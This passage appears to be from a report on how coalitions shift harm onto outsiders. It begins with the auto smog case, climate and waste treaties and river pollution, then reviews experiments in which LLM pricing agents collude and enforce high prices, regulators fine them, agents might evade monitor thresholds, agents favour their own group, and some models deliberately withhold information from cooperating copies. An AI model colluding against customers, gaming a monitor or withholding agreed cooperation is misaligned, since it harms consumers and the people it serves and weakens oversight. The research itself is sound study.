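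American regulators had faced a similar mixture half a century earlier. The federal government had encouraged car makers to work together on smog, and the industry shared patents under a 1955 agreement. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of using this cooperation to hold back pollution controls. One of these was a device that feeds unburned gases from the crankcase back into the engine, which cost the buyer $5 to $10 according to TIME's *Autos* column on the suit. Fifteen states made similar charges the next year. The State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970) alleges that in 1961 the makers agreed not to fit the device outside California until the 1963 models, although they could have fitted it nationwide a year earlier, and that some had been willing to.

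The states also alleged that the makers had agreed to fit controls only on a common date, to value outside inventors' patents jointly and to restrict publicity about their research. Under such terms, a firm gains nothing by inventing a better device first. According to the Justice Department, the makers said they could not fit exhaust controls to all their 1966 models, then fitted them only because companies outside the industry had developed similar devices. Outsiders who could offer a rival product had also put pressure on the price-fixing cartels.

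The makers denied all of this, and no court decided whether it was true. A grand jury sat for eighteen months and returned no indictment, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's decision in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The case ended in October 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement a court can enforce, in which the firms promised not to conspire over pollution controls but admitted nothing and paid no damages. Los Angeles County, New York City and several states asked to join the case, hoping for a judgment that would help them claim damages. The judge refused because they aimed to block the settlement. In 1972 the Supreme Court declined to hear the fifteen states' complaint itself and left it to the lower courts.

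In 1981 the Justice Department and the automakers agreed to let the decree lapse. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, persuaded the judge to set that agreement aside because the department had skipped the legal steps for changing a decree, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) kept the ban on agreements to delay pollution controls for only five more years.

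In 1961 Abraham Ribicoff, the health secretary, threatened to ask Congress for a law unless the carmakers fitted crankcase devices to all their 1964 models. TIME's *Autos* column reported that they chose to do so a year early, on the 1963 models, which seems to count in their favour. But *Science, Skullduggery, and Bad Faith*, a history of the device published by Ate Up With Motor, interprets the industry's first voluntary step, also in 1961, as an attempt to head off California's limits on exhaust. If so, the carmakers acted together both when they delayed in the absence of a legal requirement and when they adopted a cheap device that might spare them a more expensive rule.

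### Treaties that some countries stay out of

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions and developing countries did not. A country can meet such a limit by closing a steelworks and importing the steel. Its domestic emissions then fall, but its carbon footprint, which counts the emissions from making everything it consumes, stays the same.

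*Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), by Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr, measured domestic emissions and carbon footprints for 40 countries from 1995 to 2007. It compared how emissions changed in countries that took on limits and in countries that didn't. Because countries that ratify a climate treaty may differ from others in ways that also affect their emissions, Aichele and Felbermayr used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict ratification. They reasoned that governments that favour treaties join both, while joining the court doesn't itself affect emissions. They estimated that Kyoto limits cut domestic emissions by about 7 per cent, left carbon footprints unchanged, and raised the ratio of imported to domestic emissions by about 14 percentage points. They concluded that the treaty had at best no effect on global emissions.

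The method is open to question. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, in the middle of the period, and its exports grew enormously. If countries with Kyoto limits were also the ones that bought most from China, part of the rise in imported emissions was not caused by the treaty. In a second paper, from 2015, Aichele and Felbermayr looked at trade between pairs of countries and found a smaller effect. Countries with limits imported about 8 per cent more carbon in goods from countries without them. The data also stop just before 2008, when the limits took legal effect, so they mostly reflect how countries prepared for them.

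Moving a steelworks abroad let members of a climate agreement meet their targets but did nothing to protect them from climate change, because carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted. People near the new steelworks got both jobs and soot. Because this kind of leak defeats the purpose of the agreement, members have a reason to fix it. They have no such reason when the waste they send abroad harms only the people who live where it ends up.

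In 1988 Nigerian officials found thousands of drums of toxic Italian waste in the port of Koko, in a yard that its owner rented out for about $100 a month. The yard was like the human's lawn in the garbage game, except that its owner, though not his neighbours, was paid. Such cases led to the Basel Convention of 1989, which requires an exporter of hazardous waste to get the receiving country's consent and generally forbids trade in it with countries that have not joined.

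Derek Kellenberg and Arik Levinson tested the convention in *Waste of Effort?* (2014). They compared annual waste shipments between each pair of countries before and after one of them ratified, and found almost no evidence that ratification reduced the trade. Receiving countries may have consented to most of the waste they were already taking. A stricter 1995 amendment, which bans exports of hazardous waste from rich members to poorer ones, took legal effect only in 2019, although the European Union applied it much earlier. The customs data also can't show whether the waste that did move was handled more safely. Still, the trade continued even though poor countries took part in the negotiations and had the right to refuse shipments.

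Rivers are a cleaner test because they carry waste in only one direction. In *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* (2002), Hilary Sigman used United Nations monitoring data on biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of sewage and other organic waste. She found more pollution at stations just upstream of international borders than at comparable stations elsewhere. Border areas may also differ in other ways, such as having more trading towns, which could explain some of the gap.

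Brazil kept redrawing its county borders, so the same stretch of river could lie in the middle of a county one year and at its edge a few years later. Molly Lipscomb and Ahmed Mobarak used these changes in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers* (2017). With about 9,000 measurements from 321 stations, they found that pollution rises by 2.3 per cent for every kilometre closer a river gets to the point where it leaves a county. If that rate held over 10 kilometres, the water would be about a quarter dirtier at the border than 10 kilometres upstream. Counties apparently allowed more pollution where it would flow into the next county.

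Lipscomb and Mobarak estimate, however, that splitting counties had close to zero total effect on pollution in Brazil's rivers, probably because new counties brought larger local budgets, which paid for some cleanup. A county here is a coalition of its residents, and dividing it turns some of them into outsiders to one another. That division causes the extra waste at the new border, which remains even when another change offsets it overall.

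### A treaty that brought outsiders in

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which screens out the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Its negotiators expected the problem that later affected Kyoto. If only some countries gave up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then used in refrigerators and spray cans, the factories could move to the others. The treaty therefore required members to stop buying the chemicals from non-members in 1990, and later to stop selling them to non-members and to refuse certain products from non-members that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.

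These measures made staying out less worthwhile as more countries joined. Suppose a country earns 10 by exporting refrigerators evenly across the world's markets, and switching to another coolant would cost it 3. If members make up a fifth of the world market, staying out costs it 2 in lost exports, so it stays out. If they make up two-fifths, staying out costs it 4, so it joins. The remaining outsiders then lose access to its market too, which gives the next country more reason to join. The treaty could not take effect until its members accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, so this process was already well under way when it began.

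Threats alone would have been hard on poor countries. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members set up a fund to pay for new equipment in those countries. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every UN member state had ratified the treaty.

The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because the chemicals it restricted had substitutes and were made by only a few companies. Some of the first substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons, spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and members didn't agree to cut them until 2016. The switch still slowed climate change because the old chemicals also warmed the planet strongly. Economists can't be sure how much of the treaty's success came from its trade measures, since most countries joined before the measures had been tested for long.

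Members brought outsiders in to protect their own citizens, not out of concern for the outsiders, because an outsider's CFCs thinned the ozone over the members' countries too. In the earlier examples, by contrast, the coalition's members lose nothing when the excluded town stays outside, and may save money.

### What carries over to AI systems

Outsiders gained in these cases because human coalitions share air, courts and voters with everyone else. Ultraviolet light can cause skin cancer in negotiators as well as in everyone else. It also makes plastics brittle, but machines can be shielded or rebuilt. Daimler had a reason to confess because a public authority could fine it. The car makers fitted the crankcase device early because voters in smoggy cities could elect people who would pass a law. A coalition of AI systems would face these pressures only if people kept control of the courts,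 the markets and the means of punishment.

The Brazilian result is harder to dismiss because people on either side of a county line drink from the same river system, obey the same national laws, vote in the same presidential elections and often have relatives on the other side. Only the county line separated them, and that was enough for more waste to go into the last few kilometres of river before it.

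The records are less useful for predicting how long a coalition of AI systems would last. Software that renegotiates in seconds might avoid the disputes that ended a quarter of the closely studied cartels. New competitors ended more of those cartels than disputes did, and they might arrive faster if a company can copy a trained system in an afternoon instead of having to build a shipping line. But the new competitors would also be AI systems. Customers are better off when a rival undercuts a cartel and it collapses, but the settlement at the end of the waste pipe would just have a different producer upstream.

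## Whether AI agents' coalitions hold together in experiments

Human cartels kept their members in line with meetings, hearings and payments between firms. The AI agents in most pricing experiments cannot talk to one another and see only the prices their rivals charge. If high prices last in such a market, either undercutting rivals is unprofitable because they would punish it, or it would be profitable but no agent tries it. In the second case, nothing enforces the coalition, so it can fall apart as soon as one member looks for an advantage.

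### High prices without an agreement

Many of these experiments use a market from a 2020 paper by Emilio Calvano and three co-authors. Two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 to make. Each sets a price every period, and as one raises its price, some customers switch to the other or buy nothing. If each seller maximises only its profit for that period, both charge about $1.47, the competitive price. A single owner of both products would charge about $1.92 and earn about 50% more than the two competing sellers combined. But if one seller cuts its price to $1.66 while the other stays at $1.92, it earns about a fifth more until the other responds.

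Calvano's sellers were Q-learning programs, which continually update their estimates of how profitable each price is, given the sellers' prices in the previous period, and experiment less as they learn. Pairs of these programs settled on prices well above the competitive level without exchanging messages, and each responded to a price cut with cuts of its own. Other economists have since argued that the high prices result from how the programs learn, not from the threat of retaliation.

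Language models can set prices without such training. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports that Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for both sellers for 300 periods at a time. They told the agents to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion. Prices rose above the competitive level, and sometimes above the monopoly price. They rose less when the researchers also reminded the agents that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

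Fish and her co-authors found two signs that agents kept prices up to avoid a price war. When they restarted a run from an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with concerns about price wars, the agent charged more. Agents also responded to their rivals' price cuts. Under the original instructions, when one seller cut its price by 10 cents, the other lowered its next price by about 1 cent.

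But a seller that maximizes only today's profit also cuts its price when a rival does, because the rival has taken some of its customers. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, told gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to consider only the current period, and its prices still followed its rival's. The price pattern therefore can't show whether sellers are punishing each other.

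### Forcing a seller to cheat

Tran and Yu tested for punishment directly. They stopped a running market and copied it, including each agent's history and notes. In the copy, they cut one seller's price for one period, often by 10 per cent. Both versions then continued with the same random draws, so later differences between them came from the cut.

Suppose both sellers charge $1.81, but in the copy one of them cheats by charging $1.63. If the rival charges $1.63 in the next period of the copy but $1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut and scores 1. A seller that only maximises its current profit would score between 0.29 and 0.44, depending on the prices. Tran and Yu count a response as enforcement only if it scores higher than such a seller would and cheating doesn't pay over the periods that follow.

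They checked that the test could detect punishment where it existed. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 1.72 when they instructed it to punish, and Q-learning sellers like Calvano's scored 1.3. The cheater lost money in both cases. The copying worked less well for OpenAI's models, which they called over the internet. Even without a forced cut, two copies gave the same answer only 23 to 45 per cent of the time, compared with 94 to 98 per cent for models run on their own machines. This makes the OpenAI results noisier but doesn't bias them.

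The researchers measure how high prices are with an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, so $1.70 scores about 0.5. A change of currency should not affect the index if sellers are responding to the market. For example, a seller that always adds half a unit to its cost charges 1.50 when the product costs 1, and looks competitive. In a currency where the product costs 10, the same seller charges 10.50, far below the competitive price of 14.73, and its index falls to about −0.9.

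Most of the language models failed this currency test. Under Tran and Yu's own instructions, six open models had index values from 0.26 to 2.02, the highest of which corresponds to a price of about $2.39. Multiplying the currency by ten changed the index for almost all of them. For example, Qwen3-8B's index fell from 1.86 to 0.98. Two gpt-oss models, which worked under Fish's instructions, charged close to the competitive price, so they had no cartel to enforce.

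Of the nine models that Tran and Yu tested as sellers without training them, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10 per cent cut in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight runs, and its average profit was not reliably above the competitive level. GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses. The open models did so in up to 16 per cent of theirs but never retaliated, so someone monitoring only what the agents wrote would have wrongly identified several cartels.

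Programs can also reach a cartel's outcome by accident. In a second game, where agents trade an asset and each does better if the others trade less, Q-learning programs went 86 per cent of the way from competition to a cartel. When Tran and Yu forced one program to trade more aggressively, the other did not respond, and the first gained 23 per cent of one period's profit under competition. Random noise had made aggressive trades look unprofitable early on, so the programs had stopped trying them.

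### Agents that learn to enforce

Tran and Yu also trained small models, mainly Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that earned more than average. Before training, Qwen3-0.6B charged about $7.40 and earned 13 per cent of the competitive profit. After training against copies of itself, it charged about 50 cents above its cost whatever its rival did, close to the competitive price.

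They then trained it against a tit-for-tat program that always copied its last price. The model learned to keep its price high because the program would match any cut. When they paired the trained model with a copy of itself, both charged $2.00 and earned 50 per cent more than by competing. But the model had not learned to retaliate. Neither copy responded to a price cut, so undercutting the other was profitable in all three runs.

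Other agents were trained against a cheater that undercut the monopoly price by 10 to 25 per cent in about half of all periods, and they learned to match its cuts. Pairs of these agents also charged $2.00 and earned nearly the same profit. In four of nine runs, though, an agent that cut its price by 10 per cent lost money because the other agent matched the cut, and in two of these the loss was small.

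| What the agent learned from | Runs | Copies kept prices high | Copies also enforced them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tit-for-tat rival | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A cheater | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| A cheater, with some price wars forced | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| A cheater (Q-learning program) | 50 | 14 | 10 |

Even where the copies enforced high prices, they did so weakly. At $2.00 both sellers are charging slightly more than the price that maximises their joint profit, so both earn more if one cuts to $1.90 and the other matches it. Cuts of up to 5 per cent were profitable, but cuts of 20 per cent lost money.

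A price war would have worked better against the cheater, because a low enough price stopped it from cheating for ten periods. But the model started a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 answers to a cheat, so training had almost nothing to reinforce. When Tran and Yu replaced one answer in ten with a price war, the model learned to start them in all four runs. At the prices the copies settled on, however, they punished a price cut with a war in only one run. Q-learning programs, which try every price, discovered price wars in 49 of 50 runs, with thirty times as much experience.

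Whether an agent enforces a cartel thus depends partly on the rivals it met in training. A company that trained its agent only to cope with a cheating competitor could end up with one that enforces cartels, and would find out only when the agent met a copy of itself. The trained models were small, and larger models or longer training might produce stronger enforcement. Tran and Yu did not test the best models from developers other than OpenAI.

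### More sellers and mixed sellers

Human cartels with more members are usually harder to hold together. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran Calvano's market with two to five sellers, all using a mid-sized open model based on DeepSeek-R1. They did ten runs for each number of sellers and stopped a run early once all prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 periods.

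The price rises of 22, 36, 11 and 3 per cent for two, three, four and five sellers are all measured against the two-seller competitive price. Extra sellers lower the competitive price, so that baseline is too high for the larger markets. The demand formula gives the competitive and monopoly price for each market, and prices in the five-seller market still look somewhat inflated against its own competitive price.

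| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price the agents reached | Rise above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.92 | $1.80 | 22% |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.33 | $2.05 | $1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.31 | $2.10 | $1.51 | 15% |

Two sellers took 195 periods to settle and four took 542. Five never settled within 1,000 periods, so their figure is the average of the lowest prices at the end. Three sellers did best, charging exactly what a monopolist would. They may have worked out that price, or they may just have favored a round number that is also twice the cost, like the agents that Tran and Yu trained. Keppo and colleagues did not force any seller to cheat, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

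Prices also rose less when the two sellers differed. When one seller was instructed to care only about immediate profit, the increase was 10 per cent instead of 22. When one seller could not see its rival's past prices, the increase was 7 per cent. That seller held its price steady and ignored its rival's attempts to raise prices, and the rival began undercutting it.

Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program was the most disruptive. The language model kept its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the program's price jumped about, and the two never settled in 1,000 periods. Prices ended 2 per cent above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning and 8 per cent above if it was still learning. When a larger language model was paired with a smaller one, the larger led, the smaller followed, and the pairing made almost no difference to the price, which was 21 per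 cent above the competitive level.

Keppo and colleagues repeated some of these tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Two patient sellers charged $2.31, well above the monopoly price. At that price each would earn only about 7 per cent more than by competing, so customers were harmed a great deal for a small gain to the sellers. As before, mixing sellers reduced the price rise, but only from 57 per cent to 36 or 42 per cent. Collusion was harder to disrupt with the newer model than with the older one, though with five runs for each combination the size of the difference is uncertain.

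### Warnings, fines and new competitors

A regulator could try telling agents not to collude, making collusion unprofitable or bringing in another seller. Garra compared all three, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and the instructions that had produced the highest prices in Fish's experiments. With no regulator, the two sellers charged $1.73 on average. A warning that somebody was monitoring the market lowered this to $1.58.

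The penalties were modelled on the damages that courts award against cartels. Each period the regulator estimated the chance of detection from how far prices were above the competitive level, multiplied it by the seller's accumulated overcharge, and subtracted the result from the seller's profit. The average price fell to $1.51. Garra did not tell the agents about the penalty, and they saw only that high prices earned less than expected. A search of their notes found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator.

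Adding a third seller that set random prices around $1.47 had the largest effect. The two original sellers cut their prices to about $1.32, below that market's competitive price of $1.38. Three sellers charged more than two in another experiment, but there the third seller was a copy of the others and joined in, which a seller with random prices can't do. Competition from a new AI system may therefore protect customers only if it behaves differently from the systems already in the market. Garra ran each test only seven times, on one model.

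Fines also worked in a different game. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had two firms choose how much to make of two goods. Each firm could make one of the goods more cheaply than the other firm could. Agents in this game tend to divide the market, with each firm concentrating on one good, which leaves its customers little alternative. The researchers rated the result from 0 to 4 by how much more specialised and concentrated production was than under competition.

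Without any rules, 50 per cent of runs reached the most severe level of collusion. A written ban on collusion in the instructions reduced this only to 44 per cent. When a program watched the market and could warn firms, fine them between 35 and 100 per cent of a round's profit, or suspend them, the share fell to 6 per cent. Each figure comes from 90 runs across six pairings of models. The program issued 427 fines, which means that many firms did not obey the rules just from reading them.

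A penalty can deter collusion even among agents that don't care about customers, but the penalty times the chance of getting caught must be at least as large as the gain from colluding. If colluding brings in an extra 10 per round and the regulator catches one case in four, the firm's penalty must be at least 40.

However, the program looked for the same signs of specialisation and concentration that the researchers used to rate collusion. An agent could have improved its rating by spreading its production across both goods without competing harder. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to get around fixed thresholds.

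Written bans on collusion had opposite effects in two experiments. GPT-5 Mini colluded more severely when Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave it the ban, and its average rating rose from 2.9 to 3.6. But when Keppo and colleagues told two patient copies of the same model to avoid collusion, their average price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above cost. One possible reason for the difference is that a seller can easily obey such an instruction by cutting its price, while a firm that chooses quantities of two goods has no equally obvious way to comply.

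Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also paired models from different developers, and these pairs divided the market about as severely as pairs of identical models. Together with the pairing of a large and a small model, this suggests that buying from a different supplier is not enough to disrupt collusion. The pairings that did disrupt it joined agents with different goals, information or ways of learning.

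### Choosing a group

In the pricing experiments, the researchers decide who is in the market, whereas Guo and colleagues let language models choose their partners. Six agents, two each running on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, formed groups to answer questions that needed mathematics, facts and logic. In each round, the agents said whether they would rather stay in their group or move, and one agent could move. An episode ended after 30 rounds or when no agent wanted to move, which counted as stable.

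The experiment had 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six methods of assigning or choosing groups. Random groups were stable in 28.3 per cent of episodes. Asking agents for their preference produced a stable grouping in 41.8 per cent. Asking them to reason step by step raised this to 58.4 per cent, and a prompt that led them through each group's skills, gaps, likely performance and coordination overhead raised it to 73.2 per cent.

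With the most successful prompt, stability fell as the number of agents rose, from 82.3 per cent with four agents to 57.2 per cent with ten. Ten agents took 28 rounds on average, close to the limit, so some of those groupings might have settled with more time.

These rates measure how consistently agents answered, which Guo and colleagues identify as the main cause of stability. They don't show that any group resisted the temptation to leave. By the formula in the paper, each of the six agents would have received more than 0.51 alone and less than 0.20 in any pair, because coordination costs far outweighed the extra skills. Members of larger groups would have received even less. The groups that lasted were therefore those whose members all failed to notice, or did not mind, that they would do better by leaving.

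In one episode that Guo and colleagues describe as stable, a GPT-4 agent worth 0.57 alone joined two others because its mathematical ability complemented their factual knowledge. By the formula, its share of the new group was about 0.04. The prompt asked agents to judge the cost of coordination for themselves and did not give them the formula, so they may not have known how much they were giving up.

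The models date from 2024, and newer ones might calculate better and break up such groups. An agent's payoff in the game also depends only on its own group, so a group can't harm the agents or people outside it. The experiment therefore can't show whether AI systems would stay together to shift harm onto outsiders.

### Stability without an outside enforcer

Prices stayed high in many of these experiments, but seldom because the agents would have punished one that undercut the others. High prices that rest on habit may still last a long time if every agent has the same habit. They would end when an owner noticed that undercutting was profitable and changed the instructions, or when a newer model worked this out. In the meantime, customers pay the higher price, and there is no conspiracy to break up.

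The agents could not make binding promises, read each other's programs as CliqueBot does, or merge into one agent, so the results provide little evidence about coalitions of systems that can do any of these things. The agents could only watch one another and retaliate, and reliable enforcement was rare among them. GPT-5.2 responded fully to price cuts, which suggests that reliable enforcement may become more common as models improve.

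Weak enforcement can help or harm people, depending on the kind of waste. In the example of the ten AI systems and the pipe, a member of the coalition of five would save 3.5 per unit by quietly leaving its dust on the site, and if nobody punished it, the others would have reason to do the same. The pipe would fall out of use and the settlement would be safe. But if the waste were the gas that spreads everywhere, members that cheated would release more of it, and the people who had benefited from the agreement would breathe the extra gas.

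## How people and AI agents treat outsiders in experiments

The ten AI systems with the pipe send their dust to the settlement because the example assumes they care only about their own losses. Real decision-makers may also care about others. People often share money with strangers in laboratory games, and developers train language models to be considerate towards people. Experiments can measure how much of this consideration remains when players can gain by agreeing at someone else's expense.

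### Leaving out the third person

In an economics experiment, *Inefficiency and Social Exclusion in a Coalition Formation Game* (Okada and Riedl, 2005), one of three players proposes a coalition with one or both of the others and a way to divide what it earns. If an invited player refuses, nobody earns anything. A player who is not invited earns nothing either way.

The coalition of three always earned the most. A pair earned 6.7 to 30 per cent less, depending on the version, so if all three could earn £30 together, a pair could earn £21 to £28. Splitting £30 equally among three gives each player £10, while splitting even £21 between two gives each £10.50. Two players could therefore always earn more than in an equal three-way split by leaving out the third.

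Most proposers left out the third person. Okada and Riedl (1999), in a working paper with the same title, report that proposers' choices wasted between 5 and 20 per cent of the money and excluded between a sixth and almost a third of the participants. Since a proposer could exclude only one person in a group of three, this means that between half and almost all of the groups left somebody out.

Okada and Riedl explain this by assuming that proposers are selfish and that partners punish unfair offers. If partners accepted anything, a selfish proposer would invite both and keep nearly all of the £30. But people tend to reject offers they find insulting, so the proposer has to pay each partner a decent amount, say £8. The proposer then keeps £14 with both partners. With one partner, the proposer keeps £20 if the pair earns £28, but only £13 if it earns £21. So the proposer includes the third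 person when a pair earns much less than the group of three, and leaves her out when it earns nearly as much. The 2005 paper found the same pattern, with exclusion most common when the pair's earnings were relatively high.

The partners' insistence on fair treatment for themselves therefore helps to shut out the third person. Like the firm outside the electricity pool, she could buy her way in, here by accepting £1 of the £2 she adds to the pair's £28. But people need food and land to live on, so they can't keep lowering their price, and an AI system with smaller needs could undercut them.

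Okada and Riedl also ran the game in Austria and Japan and found no significant difference between the two countries in whom proposers invited, how much they demanded or how partners responded (*When Culture does not matter*, 1999).

### Someone who cannot refuse

A coalition can affect people who have no part in its deal. Werner Güth and Eric van Damme studied this situation in a 1998 experiment, *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining*. A proposer divided 120 points among three people, including the proposer, with at least 5 for each. The second person could accept the division or reject it, in which case all three got nothing. The third person had no say in the decision.

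The 216 participants, students in Tilburg, the Netherlands, played three versions. When the second person could see the whole division, experienced proposers gave that person about 40 points, gave the third about 10 and kept about 70. When the second person could see only their own share, the second person still got about a third of the points, but the third person's share fell almost to the minimum of 5. When the second person could see only the third person's share, proposers gave the second person almost nothing.

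Proposers evidently thought that the second person might reject a division that was mean to the third, but they were mostly wrong. Among participants who played all three versions in turn, the second person rejected 1 of 108 divisions after seeing everything, 3 after seeing only their own share, and 18 after seeing only the third person's. Those 18 rejections followed generous shares for the third person as well as mean ones, so the second person seems to have been using the third's share to guess their own rather than showing solidarity. Güth and van Damme concluded that experienced players never rejected a division purely for the third person's sake.

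Outsiders sometimes fared better when people negotiated freely. In *Sharing with the Powerless Third* (Schwaninger, 2021), two people could bargain in any way they liked over how to divide money between themselves and a third person with no say. The two gave themselves equal amounts more than 90 per cent of the time. The third person usually got either nothing or a full third. So a powerless person can do well if both negotiators care about her, but one selfish negotiator may be enough to leave her with nothing.

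Nobody in these experiments took anything from the third person, who at worst received no gift. James Bland and Nikos Nikiforakis came closer to the case of the pipe in *Coordination with Third-Party Externalities* (2015). Pairs of players had to coordinate on an action that raised or lowered a bystander's income. A large majority chose the action that paid them slightly more, even when it cost the bystander a lot. Many players who had shared money when deciding alone acted as if they were selfish when they had to coordinate. One likely reason is that each player has to guess what the other will do, and the obvious guess is the action that pays them both more.

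These studies use small sums and single sessions, and the participants will not meet their victims. The results still give reason to doubt that a coalition would protect outsiders just because its members are decent as individuals.

### Groups with arbitrary names

People also favour their own group when researchers assign the groups arbitrarily. In the psychologist Henri Tajfel's experiments of around 1970, participants gave more to members of their own group. *Group Identity and Coalition Formation* applies the idea to bargaining among three people, two of whom share a group identity. When one of the two divided the money alone, the outsider got a smaller share than the other group member. The outsider also seemed to have less bargaining power.

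In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave Tajfel's task to 64 AI agents in two groups. Each agent divided points between two others by picking one of 13 columns in a table. The columns at one end favoured the first recipient, those at the other end favoured the second, and those in the middle treated them about equally. The table had three versions, in which an outsider lost twice as much as a member of the agent's own group gained, the same amount, or half as much.

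When one recipient came from each group, the agents' choices shifted from the middle towards their own side, and the shift was statistically significant in all three versions. But when the researchers told the agents that the other group was entirely human, the choices moved back to the middle and the differences were no longer significant. The test found no sign that agents side with machines against those they believe to be human, though it cannot rule out a small remaining bias.

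Wang and colleagues think the agents learned from human writing to favour their own group, and that a separate norm of treating humans well restrains this bias. The norm works only while an agent believes it is dealing with a human, and the researchers report that the bias can return once the agent doubts this. Such doubt would be common in an economy where machines do most of the trading. If a farmer writes to a mining company's purchasing agent to complain about her well, the message could, as far as the agent knows, have come from another program.

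The agents in this experiment could not keep any points, so they had nothing to lose. Chen (2026) argues in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* that this accounts for much of the bias in such studies. She put eight agents into two groups with names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of each group, and all the agents involved kept a record. Chen then gave each agent separate decisions that differed in only one respect, such as whether the agent could see the group names or its own record, or whether it could keep points.

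The table shows some of her results, measured as the number of points, out of ten, by which an agent favoured a member of its own group over an outsider.

| Model | Group name alone, agent keeps nothing | Group name alone, agent may keep points | Added by ten rounds of history, agent may keep points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| o3 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
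| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

A bias of 6.2 is roughly a split of 8 to 2. Small changes weakened it. When Chen deleted the sentence telling GPT-4.1-mini that it would receive nothing either way, the share of decisions that gave all ten points to one side fell from more than half to a quarter. When she let the model keep points, it kept about four, divided the rest almost evenly and never gave everything to one side.

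After ten rounds in which each group had mostly favoured itself, 13 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured their own group more than they had with group names alone. They also favoured newcomers who shared their group name but had no record. Agents that had watched these rounds kept fewer points for themselves, but gave most of the extra points to their own group.

To find out why, Chen replaced the record with one she had written herself. If it showed both groups sharing equally, the favouritism nearly disappeared. If it showed the agents' own group favouring the other side, agents on all fifteen models did the same. The agents copied what they had seen their group do. When a member of their own group had been stingy and an outsider generous, eleven models preferred the outsider, and the four smallest still favoured their own group.

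This finding could be good or bad for people outside a coalition of AI systems. An outsider with a good record could win the members over, and a coalition that started out treating people fairly might continue to. But AI systems that trade mainly among themselves will build up a long record of favours to each other and hardly any to people. New members would then learn from that record whom to favour.

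GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split the points evenly almost every time, which suggests that the newest large models may be less prone to favouritism. However, Astra responded strongly when Chen gave it a written record of two hostile groups. Plainer instructions removed the effect of history on GPT-4.1-mini, but nine stronger models showed it in every version of the instructions that Chen tried.

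Chen's agents dealt only with other agents, and the agents that Wang and colleagues told about humans had no points of their own at stake. Neither experiment shows how an agent treats a human when being kind means giving something up.

### Copies that did not help each other

If AI systems had a strong natural loyalty to one another, they would at least help each other when helping is free. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested this with ten copies of the same model. Each copy held some of 100 pieces of information and earned money by completing tasks that needed pieces held by others. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the sender kept it. The researchers told all the agents to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

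A simple program that always asked, answered and submitted on time completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Ten copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 161, ten copies of OpenAI's o3-mini 103, and ten of the more capable o3 only 34.

To test whether o3 was unwilling to share information or unable to do the tasks, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request on the agents' behalf, o3 reached 95 per cent of the maximum, so it could do the tasks. When the system made every request and o3 only had to answer, it reached 15 per cent. GPT-5-mini and o3-mini showed the same pattern. The agents' private notes contained explicit plans to withhold information, although withholding earned them nothing. These models shared when they received a small payment for each truthful answer.

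All eight models date from 2025, so their successors may share more readily. The results still weaken the argument that copies will cooperate because they are copies. Some models treated a task they were supposed to share as a contest. Such rivalry might help people if it prevents a coalition from forming against them, and harm them if the agents are supposed to work together, for example to run a hospital.

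### Lakes, forests and disasters

Other experiments test whether AI agents can avoid ruining a resource they all depend on. In GovSim, a simulation Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, five agents fished in a shared lake. The fish that remained each month could breed, so if the agents took too many, the stock collapsed. Most models emptied the lake, and even the best kept the stock alive in fewer than 54 per cent of runs.

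Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied much larger groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They had a model write each strategy once and turn it into a program, rather than asking it for every move. Half of the 9,216 programs came from instructions to serve the group and half from instructions to be selfish. Programs from three models then played in groups of 4 to 256.

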